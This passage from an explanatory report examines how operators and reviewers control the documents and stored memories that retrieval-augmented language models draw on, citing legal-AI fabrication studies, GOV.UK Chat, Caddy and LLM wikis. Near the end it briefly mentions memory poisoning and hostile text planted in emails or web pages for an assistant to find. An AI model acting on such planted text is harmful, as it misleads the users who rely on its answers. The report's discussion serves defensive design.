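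Retrieval is harder still when the people asking do not know the technical terms. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, used 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to a government ministry. Officials had cited the relevant law in each answer, so the researchers knew which provisions a search should find. They tried word matching, embeddings and a mixture of the two on a corpus of 41,389 passages. For 52–56% of the questions, the top 200 results contained none of the provisions the officials had cited. The test was unusually hard because the researchers had removed questions that named a law.

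Every passage in that corpus was genuine law, so approving documents one at a time would not have helped. A reviewer might have prevented some of the misses by adding a plain-language summary to each provision or labelling passages with the situations they cover.

Kim and Lee also report that better retrieval could make answers worse. They fitted a statistical model of the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ × recall + β₂ × ranking,

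where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. Recall is the share of the cited provisions that appear in the top 200 results. Ranking measures, from 0 to 1, how near the top those provisions come among the 20 passages that the model receives. In one setup with GPT-4o, moving from the worst to the best ranking multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 5.2, while the same change in recall multiplied them by 0.27. They conclude that too many documents overwhelm the model.

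The data support this conclusion only weakly. Higher recall did statistically significant harm in only 3 of 12 setups, and the analysis included 36 tests of recall, so chance alone could have produced one or two significant results. The models also received 20 passages regardless of recall, so higher recall didn't give them more to read. The evidence on ranking is stronger, since better ranking was associated with fewer incorrect answers in all six GPT-4o setups. Editors may be able to improve ranking by removing near-duplicates that compete with the right passage.

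### Documents conflict or go out of date

When a court overrules an earlier decision, the text of that decision stays the same, so a search can still find it and the passage may not show that the rule no longer holds. Sources that were from the wrong jurisdiction or court, or were no longer valid, contributed to 38% of the fabricated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% of those from Westlaw.

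Removing the overruled decisions would still leave some that describe outdated law. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test as the current standard for judging abortion laws, although the US Supreme Court had discarded it in 2022. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the older case behind the test. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, so a reviewer who deleted only overruled decisions would have kept it.

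Genuine documents can also contradict each other. Lexis+ AI described a question of employment law as unsettled in one federal appeals court and cited three conflicting decisions. One was the appeals court's own recent ruling, which settled the question, and the other two were older rulings from lower courts. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, contradictory passages are insufficient unless they show which answer applies. A label with the court and date can supply that information, if the model uses it.

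Hiding outdated citations without removing the outdated text may make things worse, because readers lose the link that would have shown them the text was out of date. Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software writes the answer first, then adds citations and leaves out any that carry a warning flag.

Reviewers can prevent more of these errors than of any other kind, because the errors come from the documents themselves. They can correct a page, withdraw it, label it as superseded or give it an expiry date. It is harder to find every other document that repeats the old rule.

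### The model misreads a sound passage

Summarising a single document isolates this failure because the task involves no search and no competing source. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting fabrication, gave models more than 7,700 articles to summarise and told them to use nothing else. In results from around November 2025, more than 10% of the summaries by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained unsupported content, as did 13.6% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Rates were higher for longer articles and for complex ones, such as technical manuals. Vectara scored the summaries with its own detection software, so the figures include that software's mistakes.

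Court decisions are especially easy to misread because they report arguments that the court may reject. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, the court described the defendant's announcement that it would recognise players' intellectual property, and Westlaw reported this as the court's ruling. Reasoning errors, including this kind, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's fabricated answers, 49% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 28% of Lexis+ AI's.

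In the Korean study, GPT-4o attributed about 72% of its own incorrect answers to misinterpretation of the law and about 27% to wrong sources. The first figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o was given the question and the two answers to compare, but not the passages that the search had returned. Without those passages, an answer that misread the right provision can't be distinguished from one written without it. The search missed every cited provision for more than half of the questions, so retrieval may have caused more of the errors than these figures suggest.

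Correcting errors in documents cannot prevent misreading, but editors may reduce it by stating who holds each position and keeping exceptions next to the rules they limit. In the article on suing the government, the point that Ask Practical Law AI got wrong came in a sentence beginning with "However", and an editor could have put that point first. Vectara's lower rates for simple texts suggest that such editing would help, but Vectara tested different articles, not rewritten versions of the same ones.

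### The model prefers what it learned in training

Ask Practical Law AI also gave the discarded abortion test as current law. It cited three articles that all discussed the Supreme Court's reversal, including one that mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. The model may have misread the articles, or it may have relied on its training instead. The test had been in force for three decades, so far more of the training text probably described it as valid than as overturned. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may follow a rule that was common in its training text over a less common one in the documents it receives.

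Instructions do not reliably stop a model from drawing on its training. The Berlin chatbot was instructed to use only the FAQ, but its four answers on subjects missing from the FAQ must have drawn on something else. In the Vals AI comparison, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a judgment or law, then answered from its training and received partial credit.

In these cases, models used their training to fill gaps in the documents. It is unclear how often models instead override a document that contains the answer. To measure this, researchers would need to know what a model would have answered without the documents and exactly which passages it received, and they can't get either from commercial legal tools.

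A document reviewer can look for rules that have changed recently and state the change prominently wherever the old rule appears. The editors behind Ask Practical Law AI had already reported the reversal in all three articles. Only someone who compared the answer with those articles could have caught the mistake.

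## How can people control what the model reads?

People can write the documents themselves, choose which sources or files a search may use, or approve documents or passages one at a time. These methods differ in how much a person must review and how often.

| Design | What the person sees | What the person decides | How often | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written corpus | A draft on a subject the expert knows | What the page states | At each new page or revision | Subjects nobody has written about |
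| List of permitted sources | A site or publisher and its reputation | Whether the search may use it | Once per source, with occasional reviews | Wrong or outdated pages on a good site |
| Document approval | One document and its record | Whether it may enter the search, for whom and until when | At each new version | Conflicts with documents approved earlier |
| User-chosen sources | A list of the user's own files and links | Which of them a chat may use | For each project or chat | Documents the user doesn't know about |
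| Passage approval | The passages fetched for one question | Which of them reach the model | At every question | Passages the search failed to return |

An operator can combine these designs. None of them stops a model from misreading a sound passage or falling back on its training.

### Corpora that experts write

The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website, GOV.UK, has built a chatbot called GOV.UK Chat. It answers only from the site's hundreds of thousands of pages of official guidance. Officials had already written those pages for citizens, so most of the expert work was finished before the chatbot existed.

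The developers of the GOV.UK Chat chatbot worked with document types instead of single pages, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). They and content design specialists reviewed every document type on the site and set weights so that current and relevant guidance ranks higher in a search. They also filter pages before the search by metadata, the labels that describe a document, such as its type or date.

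More than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions in two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports an accuracy of 90%, up from 76% in the earliest benchmark. Better models contributed to that rise, so it doesn't measure the effect of the corpus. Assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published content. The answers that failed had often left out part of what the user asked for, so the remaining 10% isn't a rate of fabrication.

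The chatbot's developers verify facts against GOV.UK. If a page still gives last year's rate for a benefit, an answer that repeats that rate will pass the check. A chatbot like this therefore depends on each page's publisher to notice when the page becomes wrong. Because GOV.UK has so many pages, the developers rule out fixes aimed at single questions.

### Lists of permitted sources

A list of permitted sources takes less work because a person judges each publisher rather than each page. Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free legal and social advice, uses such a list for Caddy, a tool that drafts answers for its advisers. According to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, Caddy began with two websites, one from the government and one from Citizens Advice. A supervisor sees each draft with its links, can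 add to it, and approves or rejects it before the adviser passes anything to the client.

In a randomised trial, 80% of Caddy's responses were good enough to go to advisers unchanged, according to *Caddy*, a page from Britain's science and technology ministry, DSIT. The rest fell short even though both websites were trustworthy. The team traced the weaker answers partly to vague questions and partly to the two sites, which did not always cover specialised cases about debt and welfare benefits, and it is considering more sources. Advisers with Caddy were also 1.5 times more likely to resolve a client's issue, but that is the effect of the whole tool, including the supervisors.

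Restricting a model to trusted sources is fairly simple and cheap, according to Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice, quoted in SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025). Caddy is restricted in this way, but most of the human effort goes into having supervisors read its answers. When someone at an event for Scottish charities asked whether the supervisors were an unnecessary step, Pearson called them a crucial safeguard against the model's errors.

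Some lists are very long. In September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). The administration wants it to be the main portal for federal services, according to *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (Washenko, 2026). No single team could keep checking that many sources, so relying on such a list means trusting the agencies that publish the sources.

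The risk is greater when a chatbot answers the public without a supervisor in between. The Centre for Homelessness Impact, a British research organisation, is running a randomised trial of a housing advice chatbot that uses only authoritative sources, such as government guidance and the charity Shelter. The trial measures whether councils end up owing homelessness support to fewer people, which will show whether the chatbot helps but not how often it fabricates information.

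### Approving each document

Document approval lets an organisation exclude one bad page and keep the rest of the site. An approver reads each document before the software adds it to the search index. The software then attaches a record of the approver's decision to every passage it cuts from the document.

| Field | What it contains | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The person responsible for the content | A page that nobody updates |
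| Scope | The customers, places or products the document covers | A British rule in an answer to a German customer |
| Version | The exact text that the approver accepted | Later edits slipping in under an old approval |
| Approval date | When the approver accepted it, with the approver's name | Drafts reaching the model |
| Expiry date | When the approval ends unless somebody renews it | Old rules that look current |
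| Replacement | The document that supersedes this one | Two rules in force at once |

Sayyad (2026), in *Companies can build RAG in days*, suggests also labelling policies with the date they take effect. This start date lets an approver accept a document before it applies. The search can then follow a simple rule. At time *t*, it may return a passage only if somebody has approved the document, its scope fits the question, and

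start date ≤ *t* < expiry date.

*Control 2.16*, a community guide for financial firms that build chatbots with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, recommends similar records. It also suggests an automatic alert when content hasn't been refreshed for 90 days, or 30 days for regulatory material. This is weaker than the rule above because an expired document stays searchable until somebody acts on the alert.

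According to the guide, Microsoft's software already keeps old versions and can filter documents by author or date of change. A firm has to build the approval step itself, along with any check that a file still matches the approved text. One method is a checksum, a short code that a program computes from the file and that changes if anyone edits it. People sometimes plant false documents, which is another reason to control where documents come from.

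People can approve a document twice, before and after software processes it. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, describes a system that decides whether employees' expenses comply with company policy. A person approves each new policy when it arrives. A language model then restructures the text into passages, which a person reviews and approves before they enter the index. The second check is useful because the model may alter a rule when it rewrites the text, or separate a rule from its exceptions when it splits it.

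### A refund policy before and after a change

Suppose an online shop cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30 for orders placed from 1 June. The approver accepts the new version on 20 May, and the software then sets the old version to expire on 1 June.

| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Refunds within 60 days | Refunds within 30 days |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of customer service |
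| Scope | UK online orders | UK online orders |
| Approved | 12 January 2026 | 20 May 2026 |
| Starts | 15 January 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Expires | 1 June 2026 (originally 15 January 2027) | 1 June 2027 |
| Replacement | Version 4 | None yet |

On 31 May, a customer asks how long they have to return a lamp. Versions 3 and 4 of the returns policy are both in the index and match the question about equally well, but version 4 has not taken effect, so the search returns version 3 and the model answers "60 days". On 1 June, another customer asks the same question about a lamp they have just bought. The search now excludes version 3, and the model answers "30 days". Version 3 expires at the moment version 4 takes effect, so there is no gap or overlap between them.

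On 5 June, the first customer asks again about the lamp, which they bought on 20 May. The search returns only version 4, so the model answers "30 days", which is wrong because the 60-day rule still applies to orders from May. The filter worked as designed, and the answer follows from an approved, current document. The approver could have prevented the error by stating in version 4 that orders placed before 1 June keep the 60-day period.

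The old rule can also remain in other places. If a separate page about deliveries mentions the 60 days and has its own record, the page stays searchable until that record expires. Before accepting version 4, the approver should therefore search the corpus for other pages that mention the old period. A chat that began on 31 May may also still contain the old passage, so the software should run a new search for each question and drop passages that have since expired.

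Staff can withdraw a document from the search without deleting it. If a customer complains about an answer from May, staff need to know what the model had read. *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* (Köllisch and O'Connell, 2026) describes an audit record that shows this for drug manufacturers. It includes who asked, when, the question, the answer, and the identifier and version of every source the search returned.

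Old copies can cause trouble if the software can restore them. Ring, a home security company owned by Amazon, updates its support documents about 200 times a week. According to Kim and Singh's *How Ring scales global customer support with Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases*, the software builds a new version of the whole collection every day and can restore any version from the past 30 days. In the refund example, restoring the 31 May collection would bring back version 3 unless the search also checked current expiry dates. At Ring, people write the content, but a language model compares the daily versions on test questions and picks the one to search when customers ask questions.

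### Filters in the search and requests in the prompt

An operator can enforce a restriction on which documents the model uses in the search software, or ask the model to respect it. Ring enforces it in the software because its products differ between countries in details such as voltage. When a British customer asks how to replace a doorbell battery, the software retrieves only documents whose country label is "en-GB". Other countries' documents never enter the prompt, so the restriction doesn't depend on the model ignoring them.

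People can ask a model in the prompt to ignore unwanted text, but the model still reads it. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured how well models ignore such text. They generated documents about invented subjects in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. In one pair, the encyclopaedia entry lists a fictional government agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story recalls it as $9.5 billion.

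In one task, models received one unreliable document that contained an answer, along with 15 irrelevant ones. The prompt told them to ignore sources that were not clearly trustworthy and to answer "I don't know" if they lacked reliable information. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the unreliable document's answer almost every time. Yet the same models could identify the better sources when asked directly.

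The models did much better when the prompt also included a reliable document with a different figure, so the request failed most often when only the unreliable source had an answer. This will often be the case with users' questions, since people tend to ask about things the approved sources do not cover. The models date from mid-2025 and newer ones may do better, but a filter works equally well with any model.

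Mohammadi's one-sentence instruction worked much better, but those models only had to notice missing information, not disregard an answer they had been given. A prompt is also a weak way to steer a search, as the list of trusted sites in Iceland showed.

The software should remove expired passages before it picks the five best. If it removes them afterward, it may have none left, even if the sixth-best passage was approved and contained the answer.

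Filters only work if documents are labelled correctly. A British document labelled as German, for example, will not reach British customers. Filters also don't change what the model learned in training, which is why the developers of GOV.UK Chat both filter the pages and instruct the model to use only GOV.UK guidance. But as Sayyad points out, changing the prompt probably won't help if the right document never reached the model.

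### Abstention when no approved passage fits

After a filter removes passages, the search still returns the highest-ranked of those left. If a customer of the online shop asks about refunds on gift cards, and no approved document mentions gift cards, the top result will probably be the general refund policy. A model that has to answer will apply the 30 days to gift cards or fall back on what shops usually do. Stricter filters leave more questions without an approved document that answers them, so an operator who tightens a filter without letting the model decline to answer may cause more fabrication.

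The minimum size of the problem follows from two percentages. If a corpus covers a share *c* of users' questions and the system answers a share *a*, then at least

*a* − *c*

of all questions get an answer that the corpus cannot fully support. With 80% coverage and an answer rate of 95%, this is at least 15% of questions. A manager who sets a target for the answer rate above the coverage is in effect asking for unsupported answers, much as tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing.

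GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Its developers write that where guidance is limited, a partial answer that admits the limitation, or no answer, is better than misleading information. They also found that some users got no answer because of how they had phrased the question. The chatbot now asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous, which raises the answer rate without loosening the rule about sources. In the longer term, the developers want to pass users to the right department's support staff.

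### Sources that the user chooses

In Google's NotebookLM, users choose the sources themselves, without waiting for an editor to approve them. Google dropped that name on 16 July 2026, according to *Use Notebook (NotebookLM) with Gemini*, and its help pages now call the product Gemini Notebook. Users add files, web pages or videos, see them in a panel, and can select which ones a chat draws on. For example, a student can restrict a chat to two assigned chapters.

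People can choose sources without having read them. Free users of Google's NotebookLM can add up to 50 sources of up to 500,000 words each, or 25 million words in all, according to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*. NotebookLM can also find sources on the web, which the user imports with one click, according to Google's *New in NotebookLM*. A user who accepts every suggestion is letting the software choose the sources.

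Where the user opens a notebook also affects which sources the model can read. In the Gemini app, chats with a notebook can include web searches, according to Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*. A user of the app could therefore be wrong to assume that every answer comes from the chosen files.

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested how much fabrication remains when the user picks the documents. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked NotebookLM, ChatGPT and Gemini five questions, with 10, 100 or all 300 of the documents (ChatGPT could take no more than 100). NotebookLM fabricated something in 2 of its 15 answers (13%), and ChatGPT and Gemini each did so in 40% of theirs.

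All three tools worked from the same collection, so the choice of sources can't explain the gap. Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's citations, but the tools also differ in their models and in how they handle documents. With only 40 answers, and one person marking them, the gap could also be partly chance. The more reliable finding is that all three tools still fabricated material when given hand-picked documents.

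Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. More often, a tool presented a senator's opinion as fact, or claimed without evidence that a document was written for a general audience. Users who know their documents well are well placed to notice such errors, but only if they can tell which document a statement came from. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers use chatbots for their own work and found that the source of a statement was often unclear. ChatGPT and Perplexity, for instance, listed more sources than they cited in the text. Most of the researchers used general chatbots, so a tool that has a fixed set of files and links each claim to its source should make checking easier.

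### Approving passages for each question

The narrowest control is to pause after the search and show a person the passages before the model receives them. When Lexis+ AI was answering a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", a reviewer could have removed the source on "moral turpitude". The reviewer could also stop the system if none of the passages answers the question. But they will not see better passages that the search missed, and the model can still misread the ones they approve.

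It also matters who approves the passages. People who ask a question usually don't know the answer, so they can judge whether a passage is relevant but may not know whether it is true or current. An expert can judge all three, but has to be available for every question.

Full approval of this kind seems to be rare. *RAGTrace* (2025), a tool for inspecting how a RAG system finds and uses passages, comes close. In a user study, 11 participants each picked three questions, looked for the causes of bad answers, and then tried to improve the answers by changing the search settings, rewriting the prompt or adding sources. They adjusted the search and did not approve passages, so the study shows that people can work at this level but not how much fabrication they would prevent. Sessions took 45 to 90 minutes, or 15 to 30 minutes per question, including diagnosis and experiments.

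Gemini Notebook offers a lighter form of control. A user can start a web search from within a chat and then select which results to import, according to Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*. The user approves whole sources, and does so only when a question calls for new material.

Most operators approve documents rather than individual passages because reviewing passages takes too much work. The expense system that DoiT describes handles about 500 queries a day. At five passages per query, a reviewer would have to read 2,500 passages daily, while the expense policy may change only a few times a year. Passage approval makes more sense for rare questions with serious consequences. In Köllisch's system for drug manufacturers, for example, users must review the cited sources before any decision that affects manufacturing. They review the sources after reading the answer, so they can also check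 whether the answer represents them accurately.

### Curators' biases and omissions

Choosing which documents to include or leave out can carry the curator's opinions into answers that look neutral. Standard Intelligence's *Knowledge base governance*, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, warns that a model that is accurate and unbiased on its own may give biased answers when its documents are skewed. Checking each document for errors does not solve this because, as Ahdritz and Kleiman note, a source can be consistently right about facts and still have an ideological slant or cover subjects selectively.

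A one-sided corpus is harder to notice than one with nothing on a topic. A housing chatbot with no documents about rent increases should abstain when asked about them, and the unanswered questions will appear in its logs. If it has only guidance written for landlords, it will answer tenants' questions fluently and with citations. Every statement may be true and supported, but the logs won't show that a tenants' organisation would have given different advice.

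One reply is that an open search also selects sources, but less visibly, because the ranking of results and the model's own preferences decide which pages count. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests, for example, all the models trusted Reddit, a discussion site, more than the other unreliable sources, although nobody had told them to. An organisation, by contrast, can publish its list of sources so that outsiders can object to what it leaves out. This is a good reason to publish the list, but it does not show that the list is fairer than the web, where the landlords' and the tenants' pages are both at least available.

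Others propose keeping better records of what a corpus contains. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop of more than 50 researchers on the shared knowledge AI systems need. It recommends storing each piece of knowledge with its provenance and the context in which it applies, since few pieces of knowledge are true in every context. It also recommends that contributors follow common conventions, so that a collection does not depend on the habits of a few people. In the housing example, the label "advice for landlords" would warn the tenant and give the model the same information. But only documents in the corpus have records, so there would be none for the document the curator left out.

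To find omissions, curators need to compare their collection with something outside it. They can run a sample of questions on both their collection and the open web and read the answers that differ, much as the Icelandic researchers did. They can also include publishers with different interests. Caddy's two websites come from the government and from a charity whose clients are often in dispute with the government, so each may cover points the other leaves out.

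People other than the curators can judge the results too. Citizens Advice presented Caddy to a public panel, which Manchester Metropolitan University had recruited and trained, and asked its members about the tool's risks and ethics. The same kind of panel could review a list of sources. *Co-creation of AI technology, empowering curators of cultural heritage information* (Scharnhorst, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that archives build for their own collections. It argues that judging a result depends on what the user needs to know, and that machines cannot settle this. Even an archivist who knows what the collection contains has to rely on the user to say whether the result answered the question.

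Curator bias matters more for some subjects than for others. A shop's refund policy has one owner and one correct reading, which leaves a curator little room for opinion. But well-informed people disagree about which facts are important in deciding whether Iceland should join the EU, so a curator who picks the articles the model reads influences its answer.

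## How can people control what the model writes back?

Approving every document that people supply doesn't control everything a model reads if the system also saves the model's own text. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which the model decides when to search, describes one common kind of long-term memory as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) over the system's own history.

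### How a stored error becomes a source

If a system saved a note containing Qwen3's mistaken claim that copper horse armor provides 0 points, the mistake could reach later players and spread to other pages. Suppose the model later writes a comparison of all horse armors, and the search returns the note. The comparison lists copper at 0 points and cites the note. A beginners' guide then cites the comparison and advises players not to make the armor. The passages the model read support both new pages, so a measure of support would not detect the mistake. Both pages would remain even if someone deleted the original note.

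Mishra and colleagues consider this compounding of fabricated statements a severe risk of such systems. They also name memory poisoning, in which someone plants false text in the memory.

Some arithmetic shows how quickly errors can build up. Suppose each edit by a model introduces an error with probability *p*, errors are independent, and nobody ever removes one. A reviewer reads each edit before the system saves it and has a catch rate of *c*, meaning that the reviewer detects that share of the faulty edits. After *n* edits, the chance that a page contains at least one error is

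1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

If each edit has a 1% chance of introducing an error and nobody reviews the edits, a page with 50 edits has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% chance of containing an error. A reviewer who catches 80% of faulty edits lowers this to 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 10%. After 200 edits, the chance is 87% without review and 33% with it, so reviewing edits before saving them slows the build-up of errors but doesn't stop it.

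Removing old errors limits how many accumulate. Without review, the average page keeps gaining one error per 100 edits. If each edit also gives somebody a 5% chance of finding and removing each existing error, the average levels off at 0.01/0.05, or 0.2 errors per page.

The 1% is only an illustration, and real errors are not independent. A false page makes errors more likely on every page a model later writes from it, so a page in a closely linked collection may contain an error sooner than the formula predicts.

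### Karpathy's LLM wiki

In *LLM Wiki*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) proposed having models read mainly model-written pages. He posted the idea on 4 April as a short text for people to paste into their own AI coding assistant. He objected that ordinary RAG starts from nothing each time, so if a question depends on five documents, the model has to find and combine all five whenever somebody asks it. In an LLM wiki, the model combines them once, in a set of linked pages, and updates those pages as new sources arrive.

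The design has three layers.

| Layer | Contents | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sources | Articles, papers, images and data files | A person chooses them, and the model reads them but never changes them |
| Wiki | Summaries, pages on particular people, things and concepts, and comparisons | The model writes and updates everything, and the person reads it |
| Schema | A rules file on how to structure pages and handle new sources | The person and the model revise it together |

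The model carries out three operations. To *ingest* a source, it reads the document, discusses the main points with the person and writes a summary page. It then updates the index and every other page the source affects, and adds a log entry. One source may change 10 to 15 pages. To answer a *query*, the model looks through the index, opens the relevant pages and replies with citations. *Lint*, a programmers' word for an automatic check for faults, is a periodic review of the whole wiki for pages that contradict each other, claims that newer sources have made outdated, pages that no other page links to, and gaps that a web search could fill.

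Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit, but a model can update 15 files at once without getting bored. The person still chooses the sources, asks questions and thinks about the answers. The post gives no accuracy measurements, though Karpathy found that the index works well with about 100 sources and hundreds of pages.

The design makes it easy for errors to enter the wiki. Karpathy recommends saving good answers as new pages, but the model writes those answers from wiki pages, so they are two steps away from the sources. Lint can expose pages that disagree, but if the model misreads a source and copies the mistake into 12 pages, those pages will all agree. The model is instructed not to change the sources, but it still can unless the operator makes that folder read-only.

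### One source at a time, or in batches

Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time, read each summary, check the updates and tell the model what to emphasise, but notes that others may process many sources at once with less supervision. A person who supervises closely sees the new pages while the source is still fresh in mind, which is the best time to notice a misreading. But 100 sources mean reviewing 1,000 to 1,500 page updates, and whether that is worth the time depends on how much harm an error could do.

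When a model processes sources in a batch, it writes the pages for the fortieth source partly from the pages it wrote for the first 39, which nobody has read. Someone who reviews the pages only at the end has to work backwards through pages that depend on each other.

Some commenters on Karpathy's post have looked for a middle way. One, lidorshimoni, asked how to keep fabricated statements from slowly becoming the "ground truth" after many updates. Another, hmbseaotter, described a system that compares each new source with the 8 to 15 pages it affects and sorts any contradictions by severity. The system flags mild contradictions and continues, but it stops the run for a serious one, and a simple script blocks all saves until a person has resolved the conflict and explained how.

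With this approval gate, a person reviews only conflicts, so errors that don't contradict an existing page get through. If the wiki has no page on copper horse armor, a note that wrongly gives it 0 points will pass. The commenter also concedes that two old pages may contradict each other for a long time before any check compares them.

Batches are safer when scripts copy the facts. A third commenter, distorx, keeps about 7,500 notes about a network of computers, and scripts refresh the notes on a timer from the machines' live settings. A script that copies a setting can't misread it the way a model can an article, and the next refresh overwrites a wrong value.

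### Controls on stored pages

The simplest control is to keep model-written text in its own folder, labeled and apart from the sources. The search software can then leave out the model's notes when a question calls for an exact number, or return each note with the source behind it. An operator who loses trust in the wiki can also delete it and have a model write it again from the untouched sources.

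A second control is to require a citation for every claim and accept only raw sources as citations. The note would fail this check, because none of the passages Qwen3 received mentions copper armor. If wiki pages could cite each other, the comparison page would pass by citing the note. Lidorshimoni suggests making the model attach an exact quotation from the source to each claim. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, so the reviewer only has to judge whether the claim follows from it.

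Review before saving works best when the software shows only the lines that the model has added or removed. *Beyond Memory* (Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a template for LLM wikis from the University of Notre Dame that builds on Karpathy's idea. Its default settings let a coding assistant save changes to the local copy of the wiki without asking, but not send them to the shared copy. A person can then inspect a day's work before colleagues or their models read it. The assistant must also complete a checklist before each save, which requires, for example, that numbers come from a program's actual output and not from estimates.

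Once text has been saved, people rely on the history of changes. In the Notre Dame template, each log entry names the person and the assistant responsible, and users add to pages or amend them but do not delete them. Moreira and Sweet contrast this with another extension of Karpathy's design, *LLM Wiki v2*, which replaces an outdated claim with a newer one that has a higher confidence score. They argue that replacing the old claim makes the page clearer for current readers, but keeping it lets later readers learn from the mistake.

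Both arguments are about human readers. A search can return the passage with an old claim but not the note further down the page that withdraws it. It therefore seems safer to keep old claims on record but out of the search, as with the online shop's replaced refund policy.

The history also lets people undo changes. Programs such as Git, which Karpathy and the Notre Dame team both use, store every version of a file, so restoring yesterday's page takes seconds. But restoring one page doesn't repair the pages that a model wrote from it. Someone who deletes the note about copper armor also needs to find everything that cites the note, then everything that cites those pages, and correct or rewrite it all. Without citations, they would have to read the whole wiki to find these pages.

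### Approving stored memories

Memories are shorter than wiki pages, and an assistant may propose several in one conversation. An approval gate can be a message that shows the user each proposed memory to accept, correct or reject. How well this works depends on what the memory is about.

Users are the best reviewers of memories about themselves. Someone with a penicillin allergy will notice at once if the assistant proposes to remember an allergy to aspirin. Users are much weaker reviewers of facts about the world. If the player who asked about copper horse armor approved "0 points", the figure would appear to have been checked but would be no more reliable. A careful design would let users approve personal facts and refuse to store other facts without a source.

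Mishra and colleagues describe systems that also store memories of their own work, including records of their actions and the results, and reflections a model writes on its failures to guide the next attempt. If a model concludes that a search failed because the item doesn't exist, when only the page was missing, it may not search for the item again. A reviewer would need the log of the original attempt to notice the mistake.

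The approval message should also name the source of a memory, because one taken from an email or a web page may contain something that a stranger wrote for the assistant to find. Moreira and Sweet acknowledge that their checks, which look for the assistant's mistakes, do not catch hostile text. When several people share a memory, one user who approves an error exposes all the others to it, which is a good reason to have someone responsible for the shared collection approve additions.

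### An audit at Notre Dame

Moreira and Sweet report a case in which good records let a researcher correct two false results. Two researchers were building a program that explores a company's website while a model answers a fixed set of questions about the company. Their wiki recorded that the program had answered all 20 questions for each of two manufacturers.

In May 2026, one of the researchers tested a new version and noticed an answer that listed its source as "Prior knowledge" of the company. The model could not read the evidence on the page and had answered from its training. This raised doubts about the earlier results too. The researcher found that the program had counted every response as an answer, even when the model had replied that the information was not visible on the page.

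The wiki summarized each run question by question. The researcher searched these summaries for phrases indicating that the model had no answer, and removed those responses from the count. The scores fell to 14 and 12. After a fix to the program, new runs scored 18 for both manufacturers. The old counting had also made the program stop exploring sites too early, which probably explains why the new runs scored higher than the corrected old ones.

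This provenance made the audit possible. If the wiki had stored only "20 of 20", the researchers could have rerun the experiments, but a new run would not have shown what the first one found, since the websites and the model's replies could both have changed. Because the individual responses were on file, one person could recount them under a stricter rule. The log and page history also let later readers see the original claims next to the corrections.

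However, the audit began because a person noticed an odd phrase, not because of provenance. Until then, the wiki presented both results as sound. The recount may also have been too high, because it removed responses that contained an admission but could still have included answers that the model took from its training and stated confidently. Moreira and Sweet described their own two-researcher project and did not compare their template with simpler ways of keeping records, such as Git alone.

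### Tencent's Error Book

Ming, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, describe an LLM wiki from the Chinese company Tencent that corrects itself without human reviewers. They call the mechanism the Error Book. It works in five stages:

1. After each batch of sources, programs check the new pages for broken links and missing sections, and a language model checks whether the cited sources support the facts.
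2. The system traces each error to a cause, such as linking to a page without checking that it exists.
3. It turns the cause into a rule in plain language, such as not to add a fact about someone unless the cited source supports it.
4. It adds all the current rules to the prompt that the model receives when it writes the next pages.
5. It later rechecks the faulty pages and closes the entry if the error has gone.

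The system also repairs existing pages. A program fixes links and formatting after every batch, and a language model periodically corrects unsupported facts and contradictions.

Ming and colleagues tested the wiki on three sets of 500 questions that require facts from several documents. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched a reference answer. The full system scored between 74 and 91. Without the Error Book, it scored 3.4 to 4.0 points lower.

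This benefit is real but modest, and it may have little to do with fabrication. Across four wikis, unsupported facts made up only 5.8–12.7% of the errors the system detected, and contradictions between pages made up another 1.9–7.3%. Most of the rest were broken links and badly formatted references. The model answers by following links from page to page, so much of the gain could come from working links. The percentages are also shares of detected errors, so they don't measure how many unsupported facts a typical page contained or how many the checks missed.

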